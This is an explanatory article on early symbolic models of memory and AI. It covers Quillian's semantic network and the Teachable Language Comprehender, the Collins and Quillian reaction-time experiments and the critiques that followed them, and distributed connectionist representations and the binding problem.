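# Semantic networks and production systems as early models of explicit relations in memory and AI

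## Entities, relations and memory

Semantic networks and production systems are two early ways of representing knowledge in a computer program as separate, readable symbols. A semantic network is a graph whose nodes stand for concepts or whole propositions and whose labelled links stand for the relations between them. A production system consists of rules that each pair a condition with an action, a store of current data, and an interpreter that repeatedly matches the rules against the data and carries out their actions. Researchers developed both between the mid-1960s and the early 1980s, as theories of human memory as much as tools for artificial intelligence.

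Three bodies of work matter most. M. Ross Quillian, who wrote his dissertation under Herbert Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, modelled long-term memory for word meanings. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell modelled how people solve problems, using production systems that mainly describe short-term memory. The psychologist John Anderson covered both kinds of memory by combining a network and a set of rules in a single theory. From the 1980s on, neural networks that learn patterns of numbers largely replaced these models. Understanding why, and what replaced the labelled links of semantic networks, requires knowing what storing a relation involves.

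### One fact in three notations

Anderson (1983), in *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory*, reported experiments in which people memorised 26 sentences of the form "a lawyer is in the park" and then had to recognise them at speed. Anderson drew the learned facts as a network with two kinds of node, one for concepts and one for propositions. The proposition about the lawyer has its own node, and three labelled links run from it to the concepts it involves. The same fact also fits into a triple, or into a row of numbers:

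| Notation | "The lawyer is in the park" |
|---|---|
| Labelled graph | fact 1 —subject→ lawyer; fact 1 —relation→ in; fact 1 —location→ park |
| Triple | (lawyer, in, park) |
| Pattern over twelve units | 1101 1001 0110 |

The graph and the triple carry the same information. In his survey *Semantic Networks*, the computer scientist John Sowa writes that network and linear notations can express equivalent things, though some things are easier to express or process in one form than in the other. In the graph, for instance, a second fact about the lawyer attaches to the same lawyer node, which makes it easy to count how many facts the memory holds about lawyers, a number Anderson calls the concept's fan. Giving each fact its own node also lets other facts point to it. "Sue thinks that the lawyer is in the park" needs a link from Sue's thought to the whole proposition, not just to the lawyer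 or the park.

Both notations are explicit relational representations because the entities and the relation between them are separate symbols that a process can read, match and recombine. For example, a program can match the incomplete triple (?, in, park) against its stored triples and retrieve "lawyer". It can also replace "park" with "church" without changing the other symbols, or use the same symbol "in" to relate a doctor to a bank.

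### Patterns of numbers, and the problem of binding

The bottom row of the table instead shows twelve simple units, each of which is on (1) or off (0). The first four encode the person, the next four the relation and the last four the place. The codes are arbitrary, but the arrangement follows one that Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart sketched in *Distributed Representations* (1986), a founding text of connectionism. Connectionism is the programme of explaining and building intelligence with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. The whole pattern 1101 represents "lawyer", rather than any single unit, and each unit in it also helps to encode other people.

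In a distributed representation, many units together represent each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities. A local representation uses one unit or node for each entity, such as the lawyer node in Anderson's drawing. Local representations are easy to build and read because the network has the same structure as the knowledge it represents.

The distributed scheme lets a network generalise. Suppose the code for a doctor is 1110 and the code for a lawyer is 1101. When the network learns something about lawyers, it adjusts the connections from the lawyer's three active units. The first two are also active for doctors, so part of the new knowledge carries over automatically. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a person who learns that chimpanzees like onions and then thinks it more likely that gorillas do too. In a local network, a change at the chimpanzee node does not affect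 the gorilla node, so the designer must add a process to spread the effect. The usual choice was spreading activation, in which activity passes from a starting node along links to its neighbours.

Broad, overlapping units can also encode features more efficiently. A feature such as an edge with a position and an orientation takes *k* numbers to describe, and each of *n* units responds to a zone of possible features. If the zones do not overlap, accuracy grows only with the *k*th root of *n*. If they are broad and overlapping, with radius *r*, accuracy is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1). Doubling the radius for a six-dimensional feature therefore makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit is less specific. The gain depends on few features being present at once, because when several fall inside the same zones, the pattern no longer distinguishes one combination of features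 from another.

Distributed codes can also store arbitrary pairings, such as a word's spelling and its meaning, where similar spellings don't imply similar meanings. Hinton and colleagues tested this with a small simulated network that had 30 units for letters, 30 for features of meaning, and 20 in between. Each middle unit helped encode many words. After long training on 20 words, the network produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words and did not wipe out any single word. The damaged network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and 83 of them were the exact meaning of another word on the list.

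The weak point of such codes is binding, or recording which entity fills which role. If a network represented "the doctor hates the lawyer" by switching on the patterns for doctor, hates and lawyer in one common pool of units, it would represent "the lawyer hates the doctor" identically. Separate groups of units for each role, as in the table, solve this for one sentence at a time. Suppose a second fact is added, that the doctor is in the bank, and the code for the bank is 0101. With both facts active, the person group shows 1111 and the place group shows 0111, which doesn't determine who is where.

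Local codes have the same problem. With one unit for each person and one for each place, the two facts switch on lawyer, doctor, park and bank, and the pairing is lost again. Hinton and colleagues describe this problem using two dots on a plane, whose horizontal and vertical coordinates become impossible to pair up. A conventional computer avoids it by storing each dot's two coordinates in one record, usually in neighbouring memory locations. A network can set aside a unit for every possible pairing, but the number of units grows quickly. Fifty people and fifty places need 100 units if each person and place has its own, and 2,500 if each pairing does.

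A representation can be local without being explicit. A network that joins a lawyer unit to a park unit by an unlabelled connection is local, but it contains no symbol for the relation. Hinton and colleagues proposed distributed patterns as one way of implementing semantic networks and production systems in parallel hardware, with useful properties that the abstract schemes lack, rather than as a rival to those schemes.

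### Two memories, and the process that reads them

In this literature, "memory" refers to two stores. Long-term memory is the lasting store of facts and skills. Working memory holds the information a person is currently using, and only a small fraction of long-term memory fits in it at once. According to Anderson, retrieval from long-term memory is slow compared with the other steps of thinking, which is why retrieval time became a popular measurement. In a production system, "working memory" is also the technical term for the data that the rules match.

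A description of either store is only part of a theory. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) required a theory to specify memories that contain symbols, basic processes that operate on those symbols, and definite rules for combining the processes into whole programs. All three are needed to deduce what behaviour the theory predicts.

The Logic Theorist shows how much a program's performance can depend on what is in its memory. It searched for proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. Its developers kept its processes the same and changed only which theorems it had in memory. With the earlier theorems, it proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. It found no proof with only the axioms, but when they put back a single theorem, 2.03, it succeeded in fifteen minutes.

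Conversely, Anderson's network can yield different predictions depending on where the search starts. Suppose someone has to judge whether "the lawyer is in the park" is among the sentences they learned. If the search starts from all the concepts in the sentence at once, extra facts about the park should slow the answer just as extra facts about the lawyer do. If it starts from the lawyer alone, facts about the park should make no difference. Researchers can decide between these predictions by timing people's answers.

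The format in which information is stored also limits what any process can get from it. Quillian (1966), in *Semantic Memory*, discussed an earlier system by Robert Simmons that stored text word for word with a complete index. It could find passages that might be relevant to a question, but in general it could not answer by inference, and it did poorly on questions framed differently from the text. Quillian wanted a memory that could answer questions nobody had anticipated when the information was stored.

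### List processing

Programmers in the early 1950s typically fixed in advance where each piece of data would sit, but a program that models memory has to grow and form new connections as it runs. To get around this problem, Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw wrote a series of Information Processing Languages (IPL) at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) reconstructs the history. The 1956 version existed only on paper, and Simon's wife, children and graduate students acted out the program by hand. Its successor, IPL-II, ran on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer and produced its first machine proof in August 1956. IPL-V, which the team released to the public, first ran in early 1958.

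The basic unit in IPL-V is a cell containing a pair of symbols. One symbol gives the cell's content and the other leads to the next cell, so a chain of cells forms a list. Each symbol is the address of a cell, so an item on a list can lead to another list, and lists can be nested without limit. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon recalled colleagues who kept asking which list finally held the data. No list did, since every list consisted of symbols that designated further structures.

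For a modeller of memory, the important feature was that IPL stored three different things as data of one kind. Quillian set them out:

- A plain list joins items by unlabelled associations. The entry for "lawyer" might lead to park, church and court, with no indication of how they are connected.
- A description list joins items by labelled associations, each an attribute with its value. The entry for fact 1 would read: subject, lawyer; relation, in; location, park.
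- A routine is a list of instructions, for example the steps for looking up the "location" of a given fact.

Psychologists had long disagreed about what the mind is made of. One tradition held that memory consists only of associated elements, another that thought runs on attributes and plans. A theorist working in a list-processing language could use elements, attributes and plans freely, and Quillian thought the real question was which of them to use for word meanings and how to link them. Because routines were also lists, a program could alter its own procedures while running, though Shrager (2026) remarks, in an earlier paper also titled *Executable Archaeology*, that IPL's notation would have made this cumbersome. IPL-II's list processing prompted John McCarthy to develop Lisp, which replaced IPL in artificial intelligence.

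The ideas behind semantic networks and production systems predate the programs that used them. Quillian credited the psychologist Otto Selz with the first comprehensive theory of thought built on labelled associations. In *Preprogramming for Mechanical Translation*, Richens (1956) proposed translating between languages through a "semantic net" of "naked ideas". Sowa identifies this as the first published use of the term "semantic net". Production rules take their name from the work of the logician Emil Post, who in the 1930s studied systems of rules for rewriting strings of symbols. These systems proved equivalent in power to Turing machines.

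### Timeline

- 1966: Quillian describes a program that compares word meanings by searching a network model of long-term memory.
- 1969: Allan Collins and Quillian time people's answers to simple questions to test whether human memory has such a structure.
- 1972: Newell and Simon publish *Human Problem Solving*, which models human thought with production systems.
- 1973–1976: Anderson, at first with Gordon Bower, develops the network theory HAM and then ACT, which adds production rules.
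- 1975–1979: William Woods examines what the links in a semantic network mean, and Ronald Brachman builds KL-ONE, a network language with stricter definitions.
- About 1980: Digital Equipment Corporation begins to use a production system to configure its computers.
- 1981–1986: Geoffrey Hinton and others show how networks with distributed representations can store and learn relations.
- 2001: Tim Berners-Lee and colleagues propose the Semantic Web, a plan to publish data on the internet as a very large semantic network.
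- 2017 to the present: researchers at Google introduce the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, which has no built-in store of labelled relations.

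## Quillian's program for word meanings

Quillian tested the network on a modest task, in which a program had to find similarities and contrasts between the meanings of two familiar English words and report them in sentences. The task drew on the part of long-term memory that supports recognition rather than recall. For example, someone told that "the" can mean "her" may not see how, but easily understands it that way in "I took my wife by the hand". Quillian wanted a memory that could support this kind of recognition, and left out the emotional side of word meanings.

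### Planes, type nodes and token nodes

Quillian's network defines words using other words, as a dictionary does. Each meaning of a word has exactly one type node, which heads its definition. The rest of the definition consists of token nodes, which stand for the other concepts it uses. Each token points to the type node of the meaning it refers to. Quillian called a type node, together with its tokens and the links between them, a plane.

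"Plant" has three planes, one each for a living structure, an industrial apparatus and the act of putting something into the earth. The first plane contains a token for "food", which points to the type node at the head of another plane. That plane defines food as something a living being has to take in to stay alive. Many planes can contain a token for "food", but these tokens all point to the same type node, so the memory stores the definition only once.

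Quillian defined the full concept of a word as every node that a search can reach from the word's type node, along with all the relations between those nodes, so it includes much more than the word's own plane. This is like looking up a word in a dictionary, then looking up every word in its definition, and continuing until no new words turn up. Quillian imagined asking someone to say everything they know about machines and then to elaborate on each statement. The person might begin with moving parts and, days later, get to the stop that keeps a typewriter's carriage from flying off, and all of it would belong to the concept "machine".

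### Six links and an open-ended relation

Within a plane, six kinds of link connect the nodes:

| Link | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subclass to superclass | The larger class something belongs to | planting → putting |
| Modification | An adjective or adverb | structure → live |
| Disjunctive set | Alternatives, including a word's several meanings | air, earth or water |
| Conjunctive set | Modifiers that apply together | a house that is both old and red |
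| Subject | The first party to a relation | in → lawyer |
| Object | The second party to a relation | in → park |

The last two links, subject and object, let any token relate any two others. Almost anything can act as a relation in English, so Quillian saw no way to list the necessary relations in advance. To store "the lawyer is in the park", a coder links a token for "in" to "lawyer" as its subject and to "park" as its object. These links record what fills each role, which solves the binding problem for that fact. Since "in" is an ordinary token, it also points to its own definition, and a search can pass through it like any other node.

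The coder represents small words such as "not", "very", "six" and "perhaps" as tags on other tokens, without giving them their own nodes. A tag can restrict a property's intensity to a range on a nine-step scale. The coder can also refer back to an earlier token instead of creating a new one, so that several parts of a definition share a node. Quillian thought this sharing was very important, because dictionaries carefully separate a word's meanings but do little to show what those meanings have in common.

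Some definitions also need blanks for words that will only appear when someone uses the term. The dictionary defined "to comb" as to put a comb through hair to get it in order, but the hair in question depends on the sentence. Quillian marked such places with three parameter symbols:

- S stands for the subject of the word being defined.
- D stands for its direct object. In the plane for "to comb", D is the object of "through".
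- M stands for whatever the word modifies.

A parameter symbol can come with clue words, such as "hair" for the D of "to comb", which indicate what will probably fill the blank without excluding anything else. Linguists at the time proposed strict restrictions on which words could combine, under which a phrase such as "silent paint" counted as anomalous. In Quillian's theory, making sense of such a phrase only requires a longer path through memory.

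### A network without a fixed hierarchy

Quillian wrote that his 1966 model of semantic memory had "no predetermined hierarchy of superclasses and subclasses", and no primitive concepts from which all the others were built. The link from subclass to superclass was only one of six kinds, and coders used it when a dictionary happened to define a word by naming a larger class. A common account therefore misdescribes the 1966 model as a tree, with general classes at the top and specific ones below.

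Quillian avoided organising memory as a single hierarchy because that structure became too rigid for larger amounts of material. Earlier programs by Bert Green and Robert Lindsay had used one, which worked for a single subject, such as a family tree. In the 1966 network, a hierarchy appears only when a search begins, with the starting word at the top. For example, "typewriter" lies somewhere below "machine" when the search starts at "machine". Definitions can also lead back to each other in loops.

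### The search, step by step

To compare two words, the program looks for places where their full concepts overlap:

1. It starts from the two words, which Quillian called patriarchs, and expands them alternately, moving outward along the links from each.
2. Whenever it reaches a node, it checks for tags from earlier steps. A tag naming the other patriarch means that the two concepts intersect there. A tag naming the same patriarch means that the search has already visited the node, so it does not continue from there again.
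3. If it finds neither, it tags the node with the name of the patriarch and the name of the node's immediate parent, the node from which the search arrived.
4. From an intersection, it follows the parent tags back to both patriarchs. This gives two paths, or a single path if the search from one word has run into the other word itself.
5. A separate program expresses each path in English.

Alternating between the two words gives each search as many targets as possible, since every node tagged from one word is a place where the search from the other can meet it. The links point only one way, so the program needs the parent tags to retrace its path.

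The search spread equally along all branches until it had covered a set number of nodes, for example 400. Quillian made an exception for searches that met at a preposition such as "for". The program did not report these as similarities, because most concepts that share a preposition have little else in common. It immediately searched the words attached to the two prepositions, in case those matched too. The memories Quillian built were too small to show whether this helped.

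### "Cry" and "comfort", "plant" and "live"

The searches from "cry" and "comfort" met at "sad". The path from "cry" ran through the word's second meaning to "make", "sound" and then "sad". The program expressed this path as "Cry2 is among other things to make a sad sound", where the number identifies the meaning. For the other path it produced "To comfort3 can be to make2 something less2 sad". The program had thus selected one meaning of each word without being told which ones to compare.

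The program used the stock phrase "among other things" to show that its memory held more facts than it was reporting. An earlier version inserted the phrase at every opportunity, so it appeared four times in the sentence about crying.

Comparing "plant" and "live" gave two results. Each had a single path because the search from "plant" reached "live" itself. The shorter path stayed within the plane for "plant" and yielded "Plant is a live structure". The longer path went from "plant" to its token for "food", then to the plane for "food", where it reached "live". The program needed two sentences to express this path, stating that a plant is a structure that gets food from air and that food is a thing a being has to take into itself to keep alive.

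Quillian counted only the longer path as an inference. Suppose someone tells a machine that A is greater than B and that B is greater than C. The machine only retrieves a fact if it outputs that A is greater than B, but it makes an inference if it outputs that A is greater than C. Similarly, the shorter path restates part of one definition, while the longer path combines two separately entered definitions into a connection that neither contains. The inference is limited because the program only prints the two facts one after the other, and the reader has to conclude that a plant needs food to live.

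The program that produced the English used nodes next to the path as well as those on it, which is how "air" got into the sentence about plants. Quillian saw this as a theory of speech in which a person first has something to say and then works out the grammar needed to say it. Other sentence generators of the time started with the grammar and produced grammatical sentences with random meanings.

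### How far the network could reach

Crossing between planes greatly increases the number of possible paths. Quillian estimated that in a complete memory, where every word used in a definition has its own definition, the average node would lead to at least three others. The number of paths of up to ten steps from a single word would then be

3 + 3² + 3³ + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,572.

Without the links from tokens to types, Quillian put the number at 2,046, which is the same sum with two branches at each node:

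2 + 2² + 2³ + … + 2¹⁰ = 2,046.

One extra branch at each node thus gives about 43 times as many paths. Quillian also calculated that 850 defined words would form about 360,000 pairs. With ten connections per pair, the program could produce more than three and a half million short texts. But these figures count paths through the network and don't measure how many of the resulting statements would be true or worth making.

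Quillian tested the program only on small memories, with no more than 50 or 60 definitions, or about 5,000 IPL cells. The report lists 55 words with encoded definitions, of which at most twenty could be in memory during any series of comparisons. Coders had since encoded most of the 850 words of Basic English, a simplified vocabulary, but nobody had yet run the program on them. Quillian thought that 850 definitions would not fit in the core memory of any computer then available.

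Even so, the program almost always found some connection between two words, which surprised Quillian. It usually printed five or six pairs of sentences for each comparison, though most were trivial variations on one or two. The published examples are a selection, and Quillian noted that he suspected a coding mistake in one of them, a garbled sentence about business. He judged answers by whether a person might reasonably have given them. The examples show that the method can work, but the report gives no success rate for the comparisons.

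### Choosing the right meaning in a text

Quillian did measure performance on a different task. Daniel Bobrow, a colleague at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote a special version of the program to choose the right meanings of words in a set of dictionary definitions of "whip". The word can mean a tool for driving animals, a party official in parliament, or a way of beating eggs. The program's memory contained definitions of 52 words, including three meanings of "whip" from a different dictionary. The program ignored grammar almost completely. It counted the places where each meaning of a word intersected both with a meaning of "whip" and with earlier words in the sentence, and gave more weight to intersections close to the starting words.

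The program identified the right meaning of "whip" in all five sentences, though once by only 37 points to 36. Of the 19 other ambiguous words, it got 12 right and 3 wrong, and left 4 undecided. Quillian pointed out that always choosing the first meaning in the dictionary would have got 13 right. The result therefore gives little support to the method for resolving ambiguity. Quillian considered the method a reasonable but insensitive measure of similarity in meaning, and concluded that a better program would have to examine the content of each path instead of counting intersections.

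One of the program's mistakes was to read "egg" as the verb "to egg on" in an instruction to give eggs quick blows with a fork. A human coder who thought aloud while encoding the same text also briefly took "egg" for a verb.

### What the 1966 model left out

People did most of the difficult work before the program started. A trained adult, usually called the coder, looked up each word, decided which meaning each word in its definition had, and drew the links by hand. The coder also relied on general knowledge that the dictionary left out. Quillian found that coders needed a week or more of steady practice before the notation became automatic. The model was explicitly a theory of what a person ends up knowing and did not explain how they learn it.

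Quillian had originally hoped to automate this by encoding a few words by hand, giving the program rules for combining their meanings, and letting it read definitions of new words and add them to its own memory. After two years of work, he gave up on this as much too difficult at the time. For example, to understand "After the strike, the president sent him away", a reader has to know that presidents usually have more to do with labour disputes than with baseball. Replacing "president" with "umpire" changes the meaning of "strike". Grammar alone offered little help. When Susumu Kuno at Harvard ran one of the best available parsing programs on seven simple sentences adapted from a Basic English dictionary, it found 1,066 possible analyses for one of them.

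Another objection is to the principle that memory should store only the facts it cannot infer. Davies (1998), in a summary of Quillian's work, pointed out that such a memory would have to work out every addition from scratch. People learn many sums by heart, and according to Davies the time they take to answer counts against the principle.

### The Teachable Language Comprehender

Quillian (1969), in *The Teachable Language Comprehender*, returned to the abandoned problem of understanding text, with the ultimate goal of a program that could read newspapers, textbooks and encyclopedias. Quillian defined comprehension as connecting what a text states or implies with what the reader already knows. For example, most American readers will think of George Washington when they read about a president who once cut through the trunk of a small fruit tree and told his father about it, even if they have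 not heard the story for years and the wording is new.

The new program, TLC, had a simpler memory format with only two kinds of element, units and properties. A unit represents a thing, event or idea. It begins with a pointer to its superset, a more general unit, and can then list any number of properties. A property pairs an attribute with a value, such as "colour" with "white". Quillian also counted a verb or preposition with its object as a property, such as "employ a professional". The unit for "client" has "person" as its superset and the property of employing a professional, with a further property specifying that the client does the employing.

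The superset pointer made class membership a required part of every concept, which it had not been in the 1966 version. The familiar picture of memory as a hierarchy of classes therefore fits TLC much better than the earlier version, and Collins and Quillian tested TLC's organisation by timing people's answers. The hierarchy was still not a single fixed tree, because a superset could be a set of several units and the program could create new units as needed, such as one for Joe Smith as a boy and another for Joe Smith when angry.

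To read the phrase "lawyer's client", the program created an empty unit for each word and listed the word's possible meanings. It then examined the properties stored with those meanings, starting with "employ a professional" in the unit for "client". No word in the phrase matched "employ", but "lawyer" matched "professional", because the memory classed lawyers as professionals. This suggested that the client might employ the lawyer. The program then ran a form test, a small routine that checks word order and endings. The test required the word matched with "professional" to end in "'s" and to come directly before "client". The phrase passed, so the program copied the property into the new unit for the client, substituting this particular lawyer for the general "professional". It reported that the phrase was about "a client who employs a lawyer".

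TLC addressed Quillian's criticism of the earlier program by treating an intersection as a hypothesis to check instead of adding it to a score. It looked for a possible meaning first, then used grammar to confirm it. The program also used facts stored with more general units. For "young client", it found nothing about age under "client", so it moved up to "person", where the memory recorded that people have ages. One fact about people could therefore help it interpret phrases about carpenters, Spaniards or clients.

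The program was "teachable" in that a person at a teletype approved or rejected each of its steps and supplied missing facts and form tests. The program could apply these lessons to new phrases. The teacher attached two form tests to the relations "employ" and "by" so that the program would interpret "lawyer for the client" more fully. It then interpreted "agent for Marlon Brando" and "accountant for BBN" (Bolt Beranek and Newman) without further help, because its memory already contained suitable facts about agents and bookkeepers.

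Quillian planned to have TLC read twenty children's books about firemen, and expected it to need less help with each one. By January 1969 nobody had seriously tried this. The program's whole repertoire was the sixteen examples printed in the report and a few others. Nearly all the printed examples are short phrases about lawyers, clients and doctors, and the longest is a sentence about a client who is healed by a doctor and employs a lawyer.

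Quillian described several problems that remained:

- **Reading too much into a phrase.** The program could be made to add that a "lawyer's client" is someone the lawyer represents in a legal matter. The same rule would then wrongly apply to a lawyer's wife or a lawyer's enemy.
- **Learning from text.** TLC could translate a phrase into its memory format, but it did not add the result to its permanent memory. Quillian did not know where such facts should go. A sentence about the guns on First World War battleships could belong under guns, battleships, the war or naval history.
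- **Forgetting.** The program had no way to discard details and keep useful generalisations, which Quillian thought it would need before it could build up much of its memory by reading.
- **Keeping track of grammar.** It kept no running record of a sentence's structure, so it could waste time testing for arrangements that earlier words had already ruled out.

After more than two years of debugging and redesign, Quillian wrote that TLC was "still not performing nearly as well as we feel certain it can". The memory format outlasted the program. A later report from the same company, *Capturing Concepts in a Semantic Net*, presented the format as both a practical way to store facts in a computer and a theory of human long-term memory. Twenty years after TLC, the psychologists Jack Greenbaum and Russell Revlin still described their model, in *PSN* (1989), as its descendant. They kept its network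 of concepts and spreading search, but aimed to reproduce the main findings about how people retrieve word meanings, which they thought TLC could not do.

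## Testing the network on people

TLC understood only a few phrases, but Quillian's colleague Allan Collins, a psychologist, thought its memory format might resemble how people store facts in long-term memory. In 1969, Collins and Quillian tested this by measuring how quickly people could verify simple sentences.

A memory organized as a hierarchy of classes can save space by storing each property only at the highest class it fits, a principle called cognitive economy. It can store "has skin" once, with "animal", and work out that a canary has skin because a canary is a bird and a bird is an animal. Exceptions are stored lower down. The fact that birds fly is stored with "bird", but the exception for ostriches is stored with "ostrich", so a search starting from "ostrich" finds it first.

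The cost of saving space is a longer search. If people start at "canary" and climb one level at a time, the sentences lower in this table should take longer to verify:

| Levels to climb | Property | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A canary can sing | A canary is a canary |
| 1 | A canary can fly | A canary is a bird |
| 2 | A canary has skin | A canary is an animal |

People read such sentences, mixed with false ones, and pressed one button for true and another for false. Their response times rose with the number of levels, as predicted. Baylor University's *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, a manual for psychology students, gives the increase as about 75 milliseconds per level for both properties and classes. "A canary has skin" should therefore take about 150 milliseconds longer than "a canary can sing", a small part of a response time of more than a second.

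The model did not explain how people recognise a false sentence. Collins and Quillian considered three explanations and found no strong support for any of them, according to *Semantic Memory Redux* (Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, 2012). The hierarchy still became a standard example. Murphy and colleagues found a similar diagram in almost every cognition textbook they owned, with publication dates from 1972 to 2010.

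### Familiar properties and awkward classes

Many people mention singing when they describe a canary, but few mention skin, so "can sing" and "has skin" differ in more than their level in the hierarchy. To separate these two factors, Conrad (1972) asked people to describe various things and counted how often they named each property. This count, called production frequency, predicted verification times better than the property's level did. When Conrad compared properties that people named equally often, the number of levels made little difference to verification times.

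Conrad's result suggests that people store some properties more than once. Someone who often thinks about a canary's wings could store "has wings" directly with "canary", even though it applies to birds in general. Storing a property twice contradicts cognitive economy but is compatible with labelled links. Production frequency is only a partial explanation, because naming a property and verifying it both depend on retrieving it from memory.

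The link between a noun and a property also affects response times in more recent experiments. In *Default Inheritance in Modified Statements* (2021), people judged sentences whose nouns had an added modifier. They responded about 165 milliseconds faster when the property was typical of the noun, a difference more than twice the time supposedly needed to move up one level of the network. But typicality accounted for only about half a percent of the variation in response times.

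Rips, Shoben and Smith (1973) found that people confirmed "a bear is an animal" faster than "a bear is a mammal". The network's class links predict the opposite, because they connect "bear" to "animal" through "mammal". Langston's teaching notes, *Semantic Long Term Memory*, give the same example with a horse. Ratings of how closely two terms were related predicted response times better than the number of steps between them in a zoologist's classification.

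Response times also differ between members of the same class. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than that a chicken is, and "an apple is a fruit" faster than "a strawberry is a fruit". This is called the typicality effect, because people judge robins and apples to be more typical of their classes. A hierarchy in which every link takes the same time to cross can't explain the effect, because robins and chickens are each one link from "bird".

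### Comparing features

Smith, Shoben and Rips proposed an alternative in 1974, the feature-comparison model. It represents each concept as a set of features, some of which define the concept while others are merely characteristic of it. For "bird", having feathers is a defining feature, and being a certain size is a characteristic one. In a later defence of the model, Shoben, Rips and Smith (1978), in *Issues in Semantic Memory*, describe two stages:

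1. People compare all the features of the two concepts and get an overall measure of similarity. If it is very high, as for robin and bird, they answer "true" immediately. If it is very low, as for pencil and bird, they immediately answer "false".
2. If the similarity is intermediate, as for penguin and bird or bat and bird, they compare only the defining features. This takes longer but is more reliable.

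The model explains the typicality effect because robins share more of the characteristic features of birds than chickens do, so "a robin is a bird" usually needs only the first stage. It also explains why people take longer to reject "a bat is a bird" than "a pencil is a bird", since bats resemble birds. But in a simple hierarchy, "pencil" and "bird" should be far apart and the search between them slow. The model can also explain why people confirm that a bear is an animal faster than they confirm that it is a mammal, if bears share more features with the typical animal than with the typical mammal.

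The second stage is the model's weak point because it relies on features shared by every member of a class. Langston says these are very hard to identify, even for birds. Murphy and colleagues note that psychologists have generally rejected the idea of defining features, although comparing concepts by similarity remains popular.

Feature comparison also has trouble with things a person has only just heard of. Murphy and colleagues imagine a friend who has a new kind of dog called a "muffelet". A listener who knows nothing else about muffelets can infer that they have four legs and probably bark. The listener has no stored features for "muffelet" to compare, but can make these inferences by following a link from "muffelet" to "dog", as Collins and Quillian proposed.

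### The reply from Collins and Loftus

In *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing*, Collins and Loftus (1975) replied that critics had misunderstood Quillian. They described the original theory as a plan for building human-like memory into a computer, rather than an attempt to explain experimental data. Three of the misreadings they discussed bear directly on the experiments:

- **Each property is stored only once.** Quillian's claim was weaker: someone who learns that a robin is a bird does not immediately copy every fact about birds to "robin". They may still store some of those facts there later.
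- **All links are equal.** Quillian had allowed some links to be more important, or easier to follow, than others.
- **Classes form a strict hierarchy.** A person can link "bear" directly to "animal" without going through "mammal".

This is a fair defence of Quillian's 1966 model, which had no fixed hierarchy. It is less convincing for the 1969 experiment, which needed the strict assumptions that Collins and Loftus disowned. If people may store any property at several levels, and links may take different times to cross, a property's place in the hierarchy no longer predicts how long people need to verify it.

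Their extended theory kept the spreading search but let activation vary in strength. Activation weakens as it moves away from a concept, travels better along strong links, and fades with time. Activation from different starting points adds up where it meets, and an intersection counts only if the total is high enough. People then weigh the evidence for and against the sentence, including class links and matching or conflicting properties, until they have enough to answer.

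On this account, people judge "a robin is a bird" quickly because the link between the two concepts is strong, and "a bear is an animal" quickly because those concepts have a strong link of their own. They judge "a bat is a bird" slowly because there is evidence for and against it. This last explanation resembles the feature-comparison model, in which people also compare properties.

Spreading activation also explains priming, in which one word makes it easier to recognise a related word. In a typical experiment, people decide whether strings of letters are words. The Baylor manual gives example times of about 600 milliseconds to recognise "nurse" after "butter" and 550 after "doctor". According to the theory, reading "doctor" has already partly activated "nurse".

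Psychologists still use priming to study how memory is organised, but they don't have to assume that activation travels along labelled links. *Taxonomic structure in a set of abstract concepts* (2024) attributes priming to the features that related concepts share. People first picked the odd one out from sets of three abstract words, and the researchers used their choices to identify five categories. The researchers then ran a priming experiment to check whether people activate those categories automatically or produce them only when they have time to think.

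### Could the revised network explain anything?

Langston argues that the 1975 theory is so flexible that it can fit almost any result, and therefore loses its power to predict. If researchers infer a link's strength only from how quickly people answer, that strength can't explain the speed. The theory needs some other way to measure link strength.

The obvious explanation for fast answers was that the two words often occur together, but Shoben and colleagues noted in 1978 that nobody had published standard counts. Researchers used substitutes, such as how often people completed "All birds are ..." with "animals". Shoben and colleagues objected that meaning influences both these completions and which words occur together. A high count may therefore be an effect of similarity in meaning rather than the cause of fast answers.

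Rosch, Simpson and Miller (1976) had people learn to sort 12 strings of letters into two categories. The strings were new to them, so everyday frequency could not affect the results. People learned and classified a string faster, and rated it as more typical, if it shared more letters with others in its category. The pattern was similar even when less typical strings appeared more often during training. Similarity alone can therefore produce typicality effects, though the experiment doesn't rule out that frequency also matters for familiar words.

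Hampton, in *Associative and similarity-based processes in categorization decisions* (1997), compared response times for 531 words in 12 everyday categories. How often people named a word as a member of its category and how typical it was rated each independently helped predict response times, but only typicality was related to errors. This supports the view that people use stored associations as well as comparisons, though a theory that includes both is harder for any single experiment to refute.

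Collins and Loftus also added a separate network for the names of concepts. Collins explained in *The Trouble with Memory Distinctions* (1975) that they did this to account for Loftus's data on how quickly people could name a member of a category. Response times followed different patterns depending on whether the clue was a letter or an adjective. But Collins argued that the distinction between words and concepts tended to disappear in hard cases. Both kinds of memory had to represent sounds as well as facts, so they differed in content but not in structure.

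The criticism that the theory is too flexible is therefore largely right about sentence verification. It applies less to priming, because the theory predicts that priming fades with time. The feature-comparison model has a similar weakness, since researchers can choose its features after seeing the results.

Other network theorists tried to make their assumptions more precise. In a model by Glass and Holyoak (1975), shortcut links could skip levels of the hierarchy, and labels on links showed which classes exclude each other. The links from "chicken" and "robin" to "bird" carried the same label, so the search could determine that nothing is both a chicken and a robin.

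Shoben and colleagues argued that these labels could not work in general. Suppose A and B overlap, C and D overlap, and neither A nor B has members in common with C or D. A and B need different labels, but C must share a label with each of them. If C has both labels, any label given to D would wrongly mark C and D as exclusive. They assumed, however, that only two labels were available. The network could create a separate label for each mutually exclusive pair (A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D) and attach it to both links in the pair. That would represent the classes correctly, but a large memory could need very many labels.

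### Teaching people a new hierarchy

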